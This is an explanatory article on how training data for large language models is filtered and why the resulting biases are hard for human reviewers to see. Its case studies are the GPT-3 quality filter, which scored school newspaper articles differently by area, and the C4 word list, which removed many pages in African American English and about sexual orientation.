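# Hidden biases in AI training data that human reviewers find hard to detect

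## How training data is chosen, and why its biases are hard to see

Training data is what an AI model learns from, such as text, images, or people's ratings of a model's answers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in stages. In pretraining, which comes first and uses by far the most data, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, mostly from web material. Fine-tuning comes later and uses smaller datasets to change how the model behaves, for example so that it follows instructions. Curation is the set of decisions developers make at each stage about what data to include, how people or software label it, and how much each part counts.

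Curation can introduce bias, a systematic lean for or against a group, a style or a viewpoint. A rule that removes junk may also remove much of what one community writes, and a model trained on the rest may then handle that community's language badly. Researchers have found such biases in filters and labels through audits, which measure how a filter, dataset or model affects different groups. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) is a recent audit. Having someone read the data is a more obvious check, but it turns up many faults and seldom a bias, partly because of how developers build these datasets.

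### From web page to training set

A retired fisherman's small website about mending nets may well reach AI developers through Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that supplies most open text datasets. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) put the archive at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added every month. Commercial developers also list it as a source, including OpenAI in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Both models were trained on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

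Few developers publish the next steps in any detail. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of open models, gives a count after almost every step. Software first extracts the main text of each page and discards the formatting code. The team then had 252.6 billion documents to filter, and began with rules that took little enough computation to run on all of them. These rules removed documents that came from addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, were extremely long or short, had too many symbols or too few letters, or repeated themselves. Other teams use different cutoffs. Albalak and colleagues list rules that reject a page if it has fewer than five sentences, if it has fewer than 50 words, or if one repeated line makes up more than 30% of the text. Some developers also use a word list, removing any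 document that contains a banned word.

A small classifier, a model that sorts items into classes or scores how well they fit one, detects the language of each page. Someone has to choose the score at which a page counts as English. Albalak and colleagues report a cut-off of 0.99 for one well-known dataset and 0.5 for another, where even the lower cut-off removed 61.7% of web pages. If a fisherman writes as he speaks, with dialect words and few full stops, his pages may score too low to be kept. In the *Olmo 3* pipeline, the filtering rules and the language classifier together removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

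Most of those were copies. The team deleted exact duplicates, which left 12.8 billion documents, and then near-duplicates, which left 9.8 billion. It then removed long passages that recur across the collection, which left 9.7 billion. The team kept the page with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-duplicates. If a fishing forum had reposted the article on nets, the team might have kept the forum's version instead of the original.

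What remains goes through a quality filter, a rule or classifier that keeps the items good enough to train on. There is no agreed definition of "good enough". A common method is to train a classifier to tell examples of good text from ordinary web text, then score every page by its resemblance to the good examples. For *Olmo 3*, the good examples were chatbot conversations, sets of instructions with answers, and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The fisherman's writing therefore scores higher if it sounds like a helpful answer to a question. The classifier sorted the pages in each of 24 topics into 20 quality tiers, which determined how often each page would appear in the training data. In one example from the team, the bottom 40% of a topic is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. To set each topic's share, the team trained many small models on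 different mixtures and chose the mixture with the best predicted test results, which greatly raised the share of science and software. The final set contained 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of the starting number.

Another popular method uses a large language model to judge quality. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) includes a prompt that tells the model to read an extract from a page and award up to five points for educational value, the fifth for a text "perfectly suited for teaching either at primary school or grade school". Running a large model over a whole crawl would take too much compute, so the model scores a sample and a small classifier is trained to imitate its scores. For German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a judge that scored 500,000 documents and classifiers that then rated all 500 million. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a similar process for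 Portuguese, with a sample of 700,000. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model, describes using a different judge with the FineWeb prompt. An English prompt from 2024 thus still helps to select training data for German and Japanese models.

Developers also add text that does not come from the web. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, describes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, most of it written by other language models. The team did not check most of it for correctness. It reasoned that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that strict checking would discard those steps and make the data less varied.

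Fine-tuning needs less data than pretraining but more people. Raters label items, for instance as toxic or harmless, or choose the better of two model answers, and the model learns to produce answers like the preferred ones. The raters' own views enter the data this way, but Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that a project manager or the client who ordered the labels often selects the values that raters apply. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) lists attention checks, questions with known answers, repeat questions, majority votes and expert rulings among the usual checks on this work. These weed out careless raters, but an opinion that most raters share will pass a majority vote.

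### Where people look

Software accepts or rejects billions of pages that no person ever opens, and people are involved at a few points. They write the rules, the judge's prompt and the guidelines for raters. They may test a filter on a small sample before using it in full, as Albalak and colleagues advise. Sometimes they work out a policy that software then applies. The *Olmo 3* team, for example, had human annotators identify which types of document in its collection of academic PDFs were never meant for the public, such as bank statements. Two language models then sorted the files by type and by the personal information in them, and the resulting rules removed 4.9% of the collection.

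Reviewers of training data usually read a sample of it. The *K2-Horizon* team built a tool that displays random documents, and counts direct inspection among its most valuable practices because it exposed many problems in the pipeline. Some oddities are hard to miss. For example, 73% of the programming exercises that a language model wrote for the project ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji.

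For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten people at Google who work with language model data. All ten scanned examples in a spreadsheet, and one said, "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle." The model developers among them looked at training data only when the model's outputs surprised them. They also disagreed about what quality means. Ten people at one company are weak evidence for a general claim, and practice may have changed since, but reviewing data by hand has become harder as datasets have grown.

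A language model could read everything instead. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, estimated that a single pass over 26.5 million Slovak web documents, reading only the first 400 characters of each, would cost between about $12,000 and $90,000, depending on how one counts the overhead. At the lower rate, a pass over the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo pool would cost about $4.5 million, and a new crawl would need a new pass. Even then, someone would have to tell the model what to look for.

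Developers also have a reason to distrust human readers. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), people's sense of a good document was a poor guide to what helps a model score well on benchmarks. Researchers asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to rate about 500 random web documents, and compared several filters with their ratings. A language model used as a filter ranked a document they liked above one they did not about 82% of the time, compared with about 73% for simpler classifiers. Yet the model trained on the language model's selection averaged about 28.5% on a set of benchmarks, while models trained on the selections of several simpler classifiers averaged more than 31%.

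So developers mostly test a filter by training a model and looking at its scores. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines "quality" as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, and acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for benchmark results. A filter can therefore score well no matter whose pages it removes, unless a benchmark happens to depend on them.

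Outsiders can check even less. OpenAI's summary lists quality filtering, duplicate removal and safety filtering, and says that keyword rules and classifiers may help exclude illegal content. Anthropic's mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" for the same purpose. Neither summary gives a cut-off, a word list or the share of pages removed.

### Bias and plain error

Each of these steps introduces errors, most of which are not bias. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) distinguish bias from random error statistically in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST. Bias distorts a result systematically, while random error may distort it on any one occasion but balances out on average. If a language detector wrongly rejects one English page in fifty at random, the developer loses 2% of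 the English pages and every group keeps its share. If it instead rejects one page in fifty from most writers but one in five from speakers of a certain dialect, the dialect's share shrinks, and collecting ten times as many pages will not restore it.

"Bias" can also refer to unlawful discrimination. Schwartz and colleagues explain that US courts recognise two forms: treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than others. Filters of web text tend to resemble disparate impact, since their rules concern sentence length or vocabulary and don't mention any group. Some biases are harmless and intended, such as a spam filter's bias against spammers.

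Measuring bias also requires a reference point. Google's teaching material on machine learning uses the term selection bias for cases where the examples in a dataset do not reflect their real-world distribution. It distinguishes this from reporting bias, which arises because people write down what is unusual and leave out the ordinary. Most book reviews, for example, come from readers who loved or hated the book. The web has such biases before any developer processes it. A filter could preserve the make-up of a crawl perfectly and still produce a dataset in which few old people are represented, because few old people keep websites. Comparing the data just before and just after a filter shows what the filter does, but finding out whom the dataset represents requires figures about the population, which are much harder to get.

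### Why reading misses a lean

The most basic obstacle is that filtering removes the evidence of its own bias. On a football forum, for example, supporters of one club might write long match reports while supporters of its rival trade short jokes. If a filter drops every post under 50 words, a reviewer of the finished dataset sees thousands of sound, literate posts, nearly all from one side, and no sign that the jokes were removed. Unless the developer has kept the rejected posts, or at least a count of them, even a suspicious reviewer has nothing to examine.

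Sometimes nothing is missing from the data, but its proportions are biased. Suppose a company collects 10,000 reference letters to teach a model how to write them. Each letter is honest and well written, but 30% of the letters about men use the word "brilliant", compared with 15% of those about women. A reviewer who approves or rejects letters one at a time will approve them all. To find the difference, someone would have to think of comparing how often that word appears in the two groups.

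Training data also contains signals that mean nothing to a reader. Suppose one publisher's software leaves two spaces after every full stop, and the publisher's articles oppose a certain tax. A model may learn to associate the double space with opposition to the tax, because it picks up any regularity that helps it predict the next token. A reviewer reading for meaning will overlook the spacing, and even one who notices it has no reason to link it to the tax. Counting double spaces helps only once someone suspects them, but a statistical comparison of the articles, or a classifier trained to tell them apart, could find the pattern without that suspicion.

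### A sample of 100 documents

A sample reveals little about a bias in the proportions of different kinds of documents. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000,000 documents, 10% of them in one dialect. A quality filter might then remove 40% of the documents in that dialect and 5% of the others.

| | Before the filter | Removed | Kept | Share of kept documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect D | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 6.6% |
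| Other documents | 900,000 | 45,000 | 855,000 | 93.4% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 85,000 | 915,000 | 100% |

The filter rejects documents in D at eight times the rate of other documents, which has cut D's share by about a third. If a reviewer reads 100 of the kept documents, chosen at random, she can expect about 7 in D, compared with 10 if the filter were unbiased. But a sample from an unbiased filter would also contain 7 or fewer about one time in five, by chance alone. With the biased filter, she would still find 10 or more about one time in eight, and could conclude that the filter was unbiased.

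A sample of 2,000 documents would be enough to reveal the bias. The reviewer would expect about 131 documents in dialect D instead of 200, and since chance usually moves such a count by only 13 or so, a gap of 69 is far too large to be luck. Reading the sample would take about 67 hours at two minutes a document. She would also need to recognise the dialect, keep a tally, and know that D made up 10% of the documents before the filter ran. Without that last figure, she could take 131 in 2,000 to be the dialect's normal frequency.

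Reviewers would find the answer much sooner by sampling the rejected documents. D accounts for 40,000 of the 85,000 removals, so a random sample of 100 would include about 47 documents in D.

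## The GPT-3 quality filter and American school newspapers

OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, in 2020. Its report, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes a quality filter that other developers copied and outside researchers later rebuilt and tested. OpenAI wanted to use Common Crawl but had found that unfiltered or lightly filtered versions tended to be worse than curated collections. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens, which made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix.

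### A score and a lottery

OpenAI trained a logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, to tell text it considered good from random Common Crawl pages. For the good examples, it used Wikipedia articles, books, and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. The classifier gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word raises the odds that a page is a good example and negative if it lowers them. To score a page, it adds up the weights of the page's words and converts the total, z, to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of −2 gives 0.12.

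Nobody had to judge whether each page was good. A careful essay in the random pile counted as a bad example, just as spam did. Anything that helped distinguish the piles, including subject and tone, could therefore affect the score.

OpenAI then used random numbers to decide which pages to keep. For each page, it drew a number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and occasionally a large one. It kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the page's score. The parameter α determines how rare the large numbers are. OpenAI chose α = 9 to keep mostly high-scoring pages but also include some that looked unlike the good examples.

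The software draws numbers from 0 upwards, and the chance that a draw exceeds some value x is (1 + x)^−9. Putting 1 − score in place of x gives a page's chance of survival:

chance of survival = (2 − score)^−9

| Score | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 42% |
| 0.75 | 13% |
| 0.50 | 2.6% |
| 0.33 | 1.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.5% |
| 0.00 | 0.2% |

The filter is about 16 times as likely to keep a page that scores 0.9 as one that scores 0.5.

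The choice of α also affects how much text the filter keeps. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open dataset of the same name, used the same rule with its own classifier. Setting α to 9 would have kept 6.0% of the pages. The paper used α = 3, which kept 23.9%, because that left the amount of text needed for the dataset.

### 910,000 student articles

OpenAI did not publish the filter or the pages it rejected. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description. Their high-quality set contained 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books and an open copy of WebText, and their random set contained 240 million words of Common Crawl. The rebuilt filter correctly classified 91.7% of the test material. It may differ from the original in places, since OpenAI never said where its books came from.

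The researchers had reason to suspect bias in the filter's examples of good text. Wikipedia's editors are less likely to come from rural areas. In the copy of WebText, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, led by the BBC and the Guardian. Reddit's users, whose votes selected those pages, were 71% male in 2016, and 59% were between 18 and 29.

To find out whose writing the filter rejects, the team needed texts whose origins it knew, but most web pages carry no information about their authors. School newspapers provide indirect information, because each school's address can be linked to census figures. Teenagers all over the United States also write about similar things in them. The team collected 1.95 million articles from 2,483 schools that used the same website template, then narrowed these to 910,000 articles that 1,410 high schools published between 2010 and 2019.

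Subject and style had large effects on the filter's scores. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on a 100-point scale than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Each doubling in length added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5.

The team then averaged the scores of each school's articles and ran a regression on the 968 schools with sufficient data. A regression estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant. Scores were higher in urban counties, in ZIP codes with more graduates and more expensive homes, and at larger schools. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, and class size made no clear difference. No single effect was large. A school's average rose by one point for every increase of 14 percentage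 points in urban population, or 17 percentage points in adults with degrees.

### Two schools

The effects add up when they are all in the same direction. For example, a small public school in a farm town differs from a large public school in a wealthy suburb in all four respects.

| | Farm-town school | Suburban school | Coefficient | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county | 85% | 5% | −0.069 | 0.055 |
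| Adults with a degree | 15% | 65% | 0.059 | 0.030 |
| Median home value | $100,000 | $800,000 | 0.010 per doubling | 0.030 |
| Number of students | 250 | 2,000 | 0.006 per doubling | 0.018 |
| Total | | | | 0.133 |

If the farm-town school's articles score 0.20 on average, the suburban school's should average about 0.33. Under OpenAI's keep rule, an article that scores 0.20 has a 0.50% chance of being kept, and one that scores 0.33 has a 0.99% chance. Of 10,000 articles from each school, about 50 from the farm town would reach the training data, compared with about 99 from the suburb, or roughly twice as many.

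Applying the rule to an average score gives only an approximation, because the rule works on single articles and a few high scorers can account for most of the survivors. Suppose nine in ten of a school's articles score 0.11 and the rest score 0.99. The average is still about 0.20, but about 9% of the articles survive, nearly twenty times the share calculated from the average. If every suburban article scored 0.13 higher than a farm-town counterpart, suburban articles would survive 1.8 to 3 times as often, depending on the scores. If a handful of articles produced the gap in averages, the ratio could fall outside that range.

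A reviewer of the finished dataset would be unlikely to notice this bias, because an article about a school play doesn't mention local house prices. The team could find it because they had the unfiltered articles and could match them with outside data.

The regression explains only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores (R² = 0.14). It also omits the subjects that students wrote about. Rural papers may score lower because they print more announcements and less national politics, or because of how their students write, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

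The figures also cannot cleanly separate the effects of wealth, location and politics. When the team added the Republican share of the 2016 vote, it had a strong negative association with scores, and the effects of home values and rural location were no longer statistically significant. The team left the vote out of its main analysis because it thought wealth and geography were more plausible influences on students' writing than their parents' politics. That is reasonable, but a political bias in the training data remains possible. Adding the racial make-up of schools changed the results less, although home values again lost significance.

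The sample also leaves out schools without a newspaper website and probably some of the richest schools, which may run their own publishing platforms. The team expected both groups to continue the trend but had no data on them.

### Sound news, good essays and prize-winning books

A possible defence of the filter is that the suburban articles are better. Gururangan and colleagues did not grade the students' work, but they compared the filter's scores with other people's judgements of quality.

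"Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" found no significant difference between the quality scores of about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. A classifier that counts words can recognise the vocabulary of journalism but cannot check whether an article is true.

They also scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The filter's scores were only weakly related to the examiners' grades (a correlation of 0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. An essay with a medium grade would score about 0.74 if it discussed whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, but about 0.04 if it discussed whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw out personal stories. Under the keep rule, the essay on advertising is therefore about 50 times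 as likely to be kept.

The filter scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and even below fan fiction. The team noted that prizes, exams and fact-checkers have biases of their own, and concluded that there is "no truly general-purpose corpus". The comparisons show that the filter's score is poor evidence that the rural articles were worse than the suburban ones, though they don't show that the rural articles were as good.

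### Ten million websites

School newspapers are a narrow genre. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied adults across the web, using self-descriptions of people and organisations from 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl. They used software to extract occupations, interests and locations, and paired each description with another page from the same site. They then ran six quality filters, including a copy of GPT-3's, and four English detectors on those other pages.

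For most of the filters, the team simulated a strict version that keeps only the top-scoring 10% of pages and a lenient one that removes only the bottom 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, the strict version would keep about 10% of each profession's pages and the lenient one would remove about 10%. The strict version of the copy of the GPT-3 filter kept 38% of news correspondents' pages, 37% of game developers' and 34% of historians'. The lenient version removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. By subject, pages about news and film were more likely than average to be kept, and pages about housing and cleaning services were more likely to be removed.

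These results suggest that quality classifiers largely detect subject matter. In a regression, many subjects had a stronger effect on the classifiers' scores than the website's region or whether it belonged to a person or an organisation. Filters trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia favoured news, while those trained on Wikipedia itself favoured entertainment and science. Pages that used more of a favoured profession's vocabulary scored even higher, but using a disfavoured profession's vocabulary did not raise scores and sometimes lowered them further.

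Status mattered less than the school newspaper results might suggest. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored only slightly lower, and websites from richer countries did not score significantly higher. Individuals' sites did better than organisations' sites on almost every filter, even among sites on the same subject, although the team had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive.

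The English detectors had a geographical bias. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were partly in another language, but the detectors also misclassified English text as non-English when it contained local names of people, places or products.

The study covers only people who have a website with a page about themselves, and it does not examine race or gender, which people state less often on such pages. It also tests each filter alone, while developers apply several in a row.

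### What such a classifier selects

Developers usually assume that a quality classifier finds web pages that resemble their good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, an Apple study that first appeared in 2025 under another title. They trained classifiers with several sets of good examples, used each classifier to filter the same web data at varying levels of strictness, and trained small models on the filtered data. They measured how accurately each model answered school science questions and how well it predicted the good examples.

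Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers. If the filters had worked by finding text like the good examples, stricter filtering should also have made the models better at predicting those examples. For most sets of examples, the predictions improved only up to a point and then got worse. Some models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the good examples less well than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

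An ideal classifier scores a kind of text by comparing how common it is among the good examples with how common it is on the web. For example, personal letters might make up 10% of the good examples and 5% of the web, while legal summaries make up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. Letters then score 10/(10 + 5) = 0.67, and legal summaries score 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91. A strict cut-off would keep the summaries and drop the letters, even though letters are ten times as common among the good examples.

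The Apple team saw this happen when it divided one set of good examples into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, models got better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The filter was in effect rejecting part of the collection it was supposed to imitate. Adding a group's writing to the good examples may therefore not protect that group, because writing that is also common on the web at large can still score too low.

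Classifiers also pick up accidental features. In one of the Apple experiments, the good examples were instructions and answers shorter than most web pages, and the classifier learned to score short pages higher. It still did so after the team removed long texts from the examples, and stopped only when the team matched the lengths of the web pages used in training. The copy of GPT-3's filter favored longer texts, adding 9 points for each doubling in length. Whether a classifier prefers short or long texts can thus depend on which examples the developer chose.

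### Filters since GPT-3

The good examples have changed since 2020. *DataComp-LM* compared several sets, including a mixture like OpenAI's, and for its final dataset used instructions and Reddit explanations like those the Olmo 3 team later chose. Many developers now use a language model's ratings instead. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on models for English and French, describes a classifier trained on 500,000 rated documents. The rating criteria included correct grammar and suitability for the audience. *From Data to Device* (2026) uses FineWeb's measure, educational value, to choose text for a German model that runs on phones. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and by default keeps the top 10% of the text.

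Classifiers based on a prompt about educational value also respond to writing style, even though educational value sounds less arbitrary than similarity to Reddit links. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* reports a test of three such classifiers, including the widely used one from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions. The average score, on a scale of 0 to 5, rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and by more than 0.4 with the other two. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the documents crossed the usual cut-off of 3 only after the rewrite.

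The rewriting model may have made some muddled pages clearer and so more useful for teaching, which would justify part of the increase. But the average score rose in all 26 subject areas that the researchers examined with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. A good explanation in a chatty style is therefore at a disadvantage against the same explanation in the style of an encyclopedia. The subject also affects the score, as it does with GPT-3's filter, and science was among the highest-scoring areas.

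Some of the problem comes from the language model that supplies the ratings. When three people rated each of 100 documents using the same prompt the model was given, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. That figure probably overstates the usual gap, because the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting.

Developers' own tests rarely look for this kind of bias. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes two ways of comparing classifiers. One is to examine the 20 documents that rise most in rank and the 20 that fall most, looking for patterns in features such as grammar and symbols. The other is to train a one-billion-parameter model on each classifier's selection and average its rank across benchmarks. Neither method involves counting whose pages a classifier removes. The school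 newspaper and AboutMe studies did count this, but they did not test any filter based on a language model's ratings, so their figures may not apply to such filters.

### The case for filtering

Developers use quality filters because they improve models' scores on the usual tests. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) cites results for FineWeb-Edu in which a model trained on the filtered text did better than models trained on unfiltered text on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. The German phone model's developers trained one version on the data their pipeline had rejected, and that version did worst on German tasks.

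A strict filter leaves less text, but developers can train on that text more than once. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that, with suitable changes to the training method, up to ten passes over a heavily filtered dataset can give better results than one pass over a dataset ten times as large.

Filtering can go too far, however. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) applied OpenAI's keep rule at six values of α, keeping the same amount of text each time, and compared the resulting models. According to Gururangan and colleagues' summary, aggressive filtering made the models worse at practical tasks.

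In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether filters would still be needed if computing power were unlimited. They took a random sample of Common Crawl and applied five filters to it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, for increasing lengths of time. Small models did better with filtered data, but models with at least 330 million parameters, when trained for long enough, did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions. Large models could even learn something from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

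The researchers judged the models by how well they predicted three collections of clean English text, two of them educational or textbook-like. The pages that filters reject therefore helped models predict the kind of text that filters keep. For the whole of Common Crawl, the team estimated that training without the filter would start to give better results at about 10^30 computing operations, some 2,000 times its estimate for the largest training runs so far. Filtering still makes sense today, mainly because computing power is scarce, but that doesn't mean the rejected pages are worthless.

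The biases in the school study are small, as a developer could also point out. Each factor moves the average score by a point or so, and an article's subject matters much more than the town it comes from. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is unavoidable. But subject is hardly a neutral criterion if it determines whether home inspectors or historians get into the training data.

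Better test results do not settle the question either. The Apple team found that stricter filtering makes the selected text more like common benchmarks, which consist largely of exam-style questions. Text about university research may well help a model answer these, while a home inspector's advice on damp probably will not. The bias and the higher scores may partly share a cause. If so, developers who rely on benchmarks will have little reason to correct the bias.

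### What reaches the model

None of these studies shows that GPT-3 served rural students worse than urban ones. Gururangan and colleagues cite behaviour consistent with such a bias, such as dialogue systems that perform poorly on minority dialects and GPT-3's tendency to produce stereotypes and misinformation. But models trained on the unfiltered web might behave the same way. The researchers left the link between the filter and the model's behaviour to future work.

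GPT-3's training mix makes it hard to isolate the filter's effect on the model. Besides the filtered pages, OpenAI trained the model directly on the filter's examples of good text and gave them extra weight. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average, but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. Any lean in GPT-3 towards the language of news and encyclopedias could therefore have arisen without the filter.

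The closest thing to experimental evidence is the Apple result on the lowest-scoring good examples, where stricter filtering made models worse at predicting the kind of text that the filter scored low. But those models had only 350 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and the text was not sorted by author.

A fairly simple direct test would be to train two models on the same crawl, one filtered with the keep rule and the other with the same amount of text deleted at random, and compare how well they predict articles from farm towns and from suburbs. Researchers would have to collect the articles again, because Gururangan and colleagues released only the scores and background figures for each school. Many of the student writers were minors, and nobody had asked for their consent.

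## The word list used to clean web text

A word list removes any page that contains a banned word, unlike a quality filter, which considers every word on the page. The best-studied example is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", often called the Shutterstock list. Google researchers used it to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a dataset of English web pages that many developers have since used to train language models. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version built without the list to see what the list had removed.

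### From search suggestions to training data

The list's makers wanted to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. If "sex" is on the list, someone looking for "sex education" only has to type the whole phrase. In C4, the same entry removes every page that contains the word, including a clinic's advice to teenagers. The list also contains slurs, including a form of a racial slur that Black speakers have reclaimed and that causes less offence when they use it.

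C4 began as the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Rules on length and punctuation, along with a strict test for English, cut it to 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens. The word list then cut it to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, removing about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones kept.

A longer page is more likely to be removed, whatever its subject. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and such words occur at random, a page of 400 words has a 4% chance of containing at least one, and a page of 4,000 words has a 33% chance (1 − 0.9999^4000). The list can therefore remove a long medical article because of one word and leave in a short hateful post that avoids the listed words. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) also applied the list to the Pile,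 which includes books and research papers as well as web pages, and it removed 29% of that dataset.

This is hard to spot by reading the list, because most developers would be happy to do without most of the words on it. It is also hard to spot in C4, because the deleted pages are missing. Google had published the scripts for building C4, but running them costs thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues ran them and released versions of C4 filtered with the list and without it for anyone to download.

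### What the list removed

The team took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used software to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, which is a smaller share than one might expect from the list's contents. Others concerned medicine, science, law, politics, religion, video games or infant care. The remaining 69% of the pages were not all harmless, since some clusters consisted of hate speech and pages about politics can also be abusive.

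To find out which groups the list affected most, the researchers searched for 22 kinds of identity words, such as "Muslim", "women" and "gay". For each, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the word and removal, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log [ P(word and removal) / (P(word) × P(removal)) ]

If the list removes 8% of all pages and also 8% of the pages that mention a group, the ratio of the second rate to the first is 1, and the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the natural log of that ratio, is 0. If it instead removes 24% of the pages that mention the group, the ratio is 3 and the PMI is about 1.1. Words for sexual orientations, including "heterosexual", had the highest PMI values, above those of words for racial and ethnic groups.

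The team read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". It judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were the kind the list is meant to remove, although 50 pages are too few for a precise estimate.

The largest differences were between varieties of English. The team used a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, matched to US census data on race and ethnicity. The classifier estimates how closely a text resembles the language of tweets from areas with many Black, Hispanic or white residents. The team assigned each page to its most likely variety.

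| Most likely variety | Pages removed by the list | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The word list was nearly seven times as likely to remove a page classified as African American English as one classified as white-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using word lists to filter web text.

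### How much African American English is left

The list explains only part of the dialect's scarcity in C4. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the same classifier to look for African American English, which it calls African American Language, in 12 open datasets. It found 447,032 such documents in the version of C4 without the list and 280,604 in the version with it, or 37% fewer. The dialect's share was about one document in 880 without the list and one in 1,300 with it. Either the crawled web pages contained little of it to begin with, or C4's other filters had already removed it.

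The share was similarly small in the other datasets. Among the general-purpose ones, it ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which its makers filtered only lightly. In FineWeb-Edu, the dataset of educational pages, it was 0.0009%, or nine documents in a million.

Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the classifier had picked out. They found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than half, and the classifier was less accurate when it was more confident. The readers confirmed 44.7% of the texts to which it gave a probability of 50 to 60%, but only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the texts they didn't confirm were lists of search terms and of artists such as Lil Wayne, and one was in Hawaiian Creole.

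This weakens the 42% figure. A page of rap titles could easily contain a listed word, and a classifier trained on tweets could easily label it African American English, so the list may have removed many pages that no speaker of the dialect wrote. Another result suggests that it also removed real dialect. Deas and colleagues used separate software to look for 17 grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and all of them were less common in the version of C4 filtered with the list. Leaving out "is" was the most common construction before filtering and far less prominent afterwards, so the list also changed the mix of dialect features in the training data.

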